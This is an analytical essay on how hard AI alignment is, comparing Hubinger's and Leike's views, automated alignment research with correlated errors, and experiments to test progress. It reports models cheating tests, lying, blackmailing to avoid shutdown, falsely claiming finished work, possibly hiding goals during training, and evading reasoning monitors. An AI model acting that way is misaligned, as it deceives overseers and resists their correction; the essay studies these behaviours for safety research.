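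For a single choice from a known starting point, maximizing log-odds is the same as maximizing the probability of survival, because the two rise together. When the starting point is uncertain, averaging gains in log-odds can mislead. Suppose a funder thinks humanity's chance is equally likely to be 1 percent (the hard case) or 50 percent (the easier case). Project A would double the odds, a gain of one bit, only in the hard case, and project B would do so only in the easier one. Each seems to offer half a bit on average. But A raises the overall chance of survival from 25.5 to 26 percent, while B raises it to 33.8 percent. In log-odds of the overall chance, A is worth 0.04 bits and B is worth 0.58. A funder should therefore combine the probabilities before converting them to bits.

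Yudkowsky also warned against adopting a convenient assumption just because "we're doomed otherwise". People who do this rarely stop at one assumption. If a technique needs three such assumptions, each independent and with a 20 percent chance of being true, the chance that all three hold is less than 1 percent.

In *Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs*, Ladish accepted the log-odds goal for the sake of argument but found Yudkowsky's talk of dying with dignity demotivating. The larger problem is that nobody can measure humanity's odds of survival. Saying that a technique is worth one bit of log-odds makes an opinion more precise, and perhaps easier to argue with, but doesn't give anyone else a reason to share it.

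### How hard the problem might be

How much a technique achieves also depends on how hard alignment is. Chris Olah, of Anthropic, drew a scale of possible difficulty with levels labelled trivial, steam engine, Apollo, P vs. NP and impossible. P vs. NP is the open question of whether the complexity classes P and NP are the same.

The value of training data that stops models from blackmailing people depends on how hard alignment is. If alignment is about as hard as making steam engines safe, a few dozen fixes like this might be most of the job. If it is as hard as the Apollo programme, the data is one useful component among thousands. If it is as hard as resolving P versus NP, researchers lack some essential idea, and more such data may not bring them closer to it. If alignment is impossible, the most useful research would demonstrate that and persuade people not to build much stronger systems.

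One rough estimate, made with the help of AI models, puts the work on steam engine safety at 15,000 to 30,000 person-years, rocketry up to the end of Apollo at about 3.5 million, and alignment research so far at around 10,000, with a very wide margin of error on the last figure. If effort were a fair measure of progress, alignment would be between a third and two thirds finished if it is as hard as steam engine safety, and about 0.3 percent finished if it is as hard as Apollo. But the same estimate puts work on P versus NP at only 3,000 to 6,000 person-years, less than steam engine safety. The top of Olah's scale therefore reflects the need for a new idea more than the amount of labour, so conceptual novelty should count for more for problems at that level.

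### Two readings of the same good news

Evan Hubinger and Jan Leike, who both work on alignment at Anthropic, think recent models behave well. They disagree about how much we can infer from this about later models.

Hubinger (2025), in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, calls most current language models "pretty well aligned". If developers only had to remove bad behaviour they can easily detect, he would put alignment at the trivial or steam-engine level of difficulty. But he thinks it could still be as hard as the Apollo program, because researchers have hardly encountered the problems they were worried about. People can still read what a model did and decide whether it was acceptable, but they won't be able to do this reliably for a system smarter than they are.

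In early 2024 Hubinger had listed three ways in which training might produce a dangerously misaligned model:

| Source of the misalignment | His 2024 chance of catastrophe | What had happened by late 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Learning to predict text, at a large enough scale | 5–10% | Larger models remained predictors, so he lowered it to 1–5% |
| Reinforcement learning that selects a misaligned persona, a character the model plays | 10–15% | Such personas appeared but were easy to detect |
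| Reinforcement learning on long tasks in the world, such as running a company | 20–25% | Developers had done little of this training |

The last of these worries him most. A model that has to run a business for years does better if it gathers money and influence, and enough training on such tasks might produce an agent with lasting goals of its own. Such an agent would have a reason to behave well during training, to keep developers from changing those goals. Once it behaved well for that reason, rewarding good results would no longer correct its goals.

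Older theories expected a capable AI to pursue a single goal ruthlessly, but language models turned out to behave more like a crowd of different people. That should lower confidence in those theories, and one reply to Hubinger is that researchers have therefore already learned something about the hard part. The reply doesn't address Hubinger's main worry, which is that a different kind of training will make models less like a crowd.

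In *Alignment is not solved*, Leike (2026) makes the best recent case for optimism. In early 2025 he was nervous because reinforcement learning seemed to be making models worse. Claude 3.7 Sonnet cheated on coding tests, OpenAI's o3 often lied, and most models would blackmail a person to avoid being shut down. Developers then used more reinforcement learning, and behaviour improved. In Anthropic's automated audits, Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, was much better aligned than the Claude 4 models released in May. Opus 4.5, released in November, was better still, and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 did about as well.

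Leike was most impressed that some example data, a few training scenarios and some artificial preference data were enough to reduce blackmail and similar behaviour to almost nothing. Evaluation awareness doesn't seem to explain the improvement. When Anthropic removed a dataset that had made Opus 4.5 suspect it was being tested, the model became less suspicious and also less misaligned.

This is good evidence against the prediction that more reinforcement learning must make models steadily more deceptive. It is weaker evidence about failures that the audits can't detect, since Anthropic used the audits to choose its fixes. A commenter on another optimistic essay objected that labs will keep training against whatever misalignment they observe, so their models will eventually look aligned whether or not they are.

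Leike himself says researchers are still working "on easy mode", because they can understand what their models produce. According to Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved*, Hubinger and Ryan Greenblatt agree that the hardest problem is still to come. That problem may be close. OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki, wrote in *An Alien Mind* (September 2026) that AI was starting to exceed human intelligence in transformative ways and that the results of large training runs were getting harder to interpret.

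Even a steady improvement may be too slow. *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026) describes more capable models as better aligned on several measures, but not by enough to match the higher stakes. If serious failures become half as common but the average failure does ten times as much damage, the expected harm from each use is five times as high, even if every alignment score improves.

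### Leaving the hard part to AI researchers

Leike doesn't think people have to align a superintelligence themselves. As in OpenAI's earlier plan, they would build an AI that they could trust to do alignment research as well as they do, and it would work on the rest. Carlsmith (2025), in *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, argues that building such a researcher is no harder than building an aligned superintelligence, and that people might be able to build the researcher even if they couldn't build the superintelligence on their own.

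The plan depends on people being able to tell good AI research from bad. Carlsmith thinks they can do this fairly well for empirical work, which they can check with experiments, as in biology or physics. Conceptual work is harder to judge because people mostly have to think about it and see whether they agree, as in philosophy. For example, experiments can show whether a probe detects planted lies, but whether people can infer anything from its success about a system that hides its goals is at least partly a conceptual question.

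Carlsmith would automate the empirical work first and use it to develop better ways of checking the conceptual work. The experiments on ten alignment failures in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026) support the first half of this plan, but the paper warns that its results may not extend to research that is open-ended and hard to supervise. Leike reports that Anthropic spent much of 2025 on methods for supervising such work and made little progress.

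Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, argue that automating alignment research could end in disaster even if the AIs doing the research aren't trying to sabotage it. Someone eventually has to combine the research into an overall safety assessment, which estimates the probability that the next model is not scheming. Nobody can safely test that estimate by deploying the model. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed in the aether, a substance that was supposed to carry light, and later experiments and theory corrected them, but there might not be time to correct a mistake about alignment.

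Combining the research is difficult because different papers can be wrong for the same reason. Suppose a model is as likely to be scheming as not, and ten papers all report reassuring results. Each result had an 80 percent chance of being reassuring if the model is safe and a 40 percent chance if it is scheming. If the papers are independent, the chance that the model is scheming falls to

0.4¹⁰ / (0.4¹⁰ + 0.8¹⁰) = 0.1 percent

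Now suppose all ten papers rely on one theory of how models behave, which has a 10 percent chance of being wrong. If it is wrong, a scheming model passes each test as often as a safe one. A scheming model then passes all ten tests with probability 0.9 × 0.4¹⁰ + 0.1 × 0.8¹⁰, and after ten passes the chance that the model is scheming is about 9 percent. Anyone who treats the papers as independent will underestimate this chance about ninetyfold, even though no paper contains a mistake. A hundred more papers based on the same theory would barely change the 9 percent.

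Human researchers share assumptions too, but Bowkis and colleagues expect the problem to be worse in research done by AIs. Copies of one model have the same training and so tend to make the same mistakes. Training on human approval removes only the errors that reviewers notice. AIs may also produce more research than reviewers can check. Current models already make some of these errors. On impossible coding tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45 percent of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished in 29 percent of samples. The researchers caught these cases easily because they knew the tasks were impossible.

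Leike had earlier thought such problems manageable. He argued that researchers can already score much of alignment research and spend only a small part of their time on judgements of taste. They could let models try many things and repeatedly replicate the most interesting results. A commenter on his essay objected that closely related models can't check one another independently, and that small judgements occur throughout research, including what to plot and which patterns to mention. The objection seems right about replication. In the example of the ten papers, repeating every experiment would leave the chance of scheming at 9 percent, because no repetition tests the theory the papers share.

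A better response is to look for assumptions that the pieces of evidence share. Safety engineers use diagrams called Bayesian belief networks to map how pieces of evidence depend on each other. If researchers identified the shared theory and a test reduced the chance that it was wrong from 10 percent to 1 percent, the chance of scheming would fall to about 1 percent. That test would reduce the risk more than any number of further papers that rely on the same theory. Researchers can only do this for assumptions they have noticed.

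Bowkis and colleagues don't estimate how much more correlated AI research is than human research, so they don't show how large the danger is. Carlsmith adds that people could automate research without handing it over, by continuing to review the work and stepping in when they see a problem. This helps with errors that people can recognize. For other errors, Bowkis and colleagues see two options: scalable oversight, or training AI on tasks that people can check and hoping the skill carries over to tasks they can't. They point out that methods such as debate don't yet have a good way to combine uncertain claims that depend on one another.

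### Evidence that would change the forecast

Researchers could run several experiments now to help settle whether gains will last. The study of ten alignment failures did not test whether its improvements survive extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks, and Pachocki thinks some kinds of good behaviour don't. A model that starts with aligned-sounding thoughts can learn to bend them when developers train it hard enough on very difficult goals. In one experiment, researchers could apply a safety technique, train the model on long and difficult tasks with no further safety training, and then audit it again. A technique that kept most of its benefit would deserve much more confidence than one that did well only at the start.

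Hubinger wants to create the danger he fears most in a controlled setting. Vending-Bench, a test in which a model runs a small business, could be used as a training task. His highest estimate would look justified if models trained for a long time on tasks like this began to hide their aims, and it should come down if they didn't, even when hiding their aims would help them.

Researchers could also publish predictions before each training run to test whether they understand how training generalizes. Pachocki says that nobody has a satisfactory theory of generalization and doubts that anyone will soon without help from more powerful AI. As an example of uneven generalization, he cites an incident involving OpenAI's agents and the company Hugging Face, in which the agents kept to a rule against manipulating people but took other actions that went against the spirit of what they had learned.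 A theory that had correctly predicted which rules would hold would justify more confidence than another year of improving scores.

OpenAI relies heavily on reading its models' written reasoning, and Pachocki reports that GPT-6 Astra is much better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol but that this monitoring is becoming less dependable. Models are getting better at controlling what they write and can do more without writing anything. Hubinger hopes interpretability can replace this monitoring, because a stronger model can act better in a test but may not be able to avoid thinking about what it is doing. Soares expects interpretability tools to fail as models develop stranger concepts. Researchers could test these predictions by planting the same flaw in increasingly capable models and recording how often one tool finds it.

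To test a review process meant for research that people can't check, Bowkis and colleagues suggest trying it on questions that experts can answer and other people can't. Non-experts would judge the work with AI help, and the experts would then mark their judgements. Another team could hide errors in a large collection of papers and see how many the reviewers catch. If reviewers miss many errors in work that experts fully understand, there is little reason to trust the same process with work that no one fully understands.
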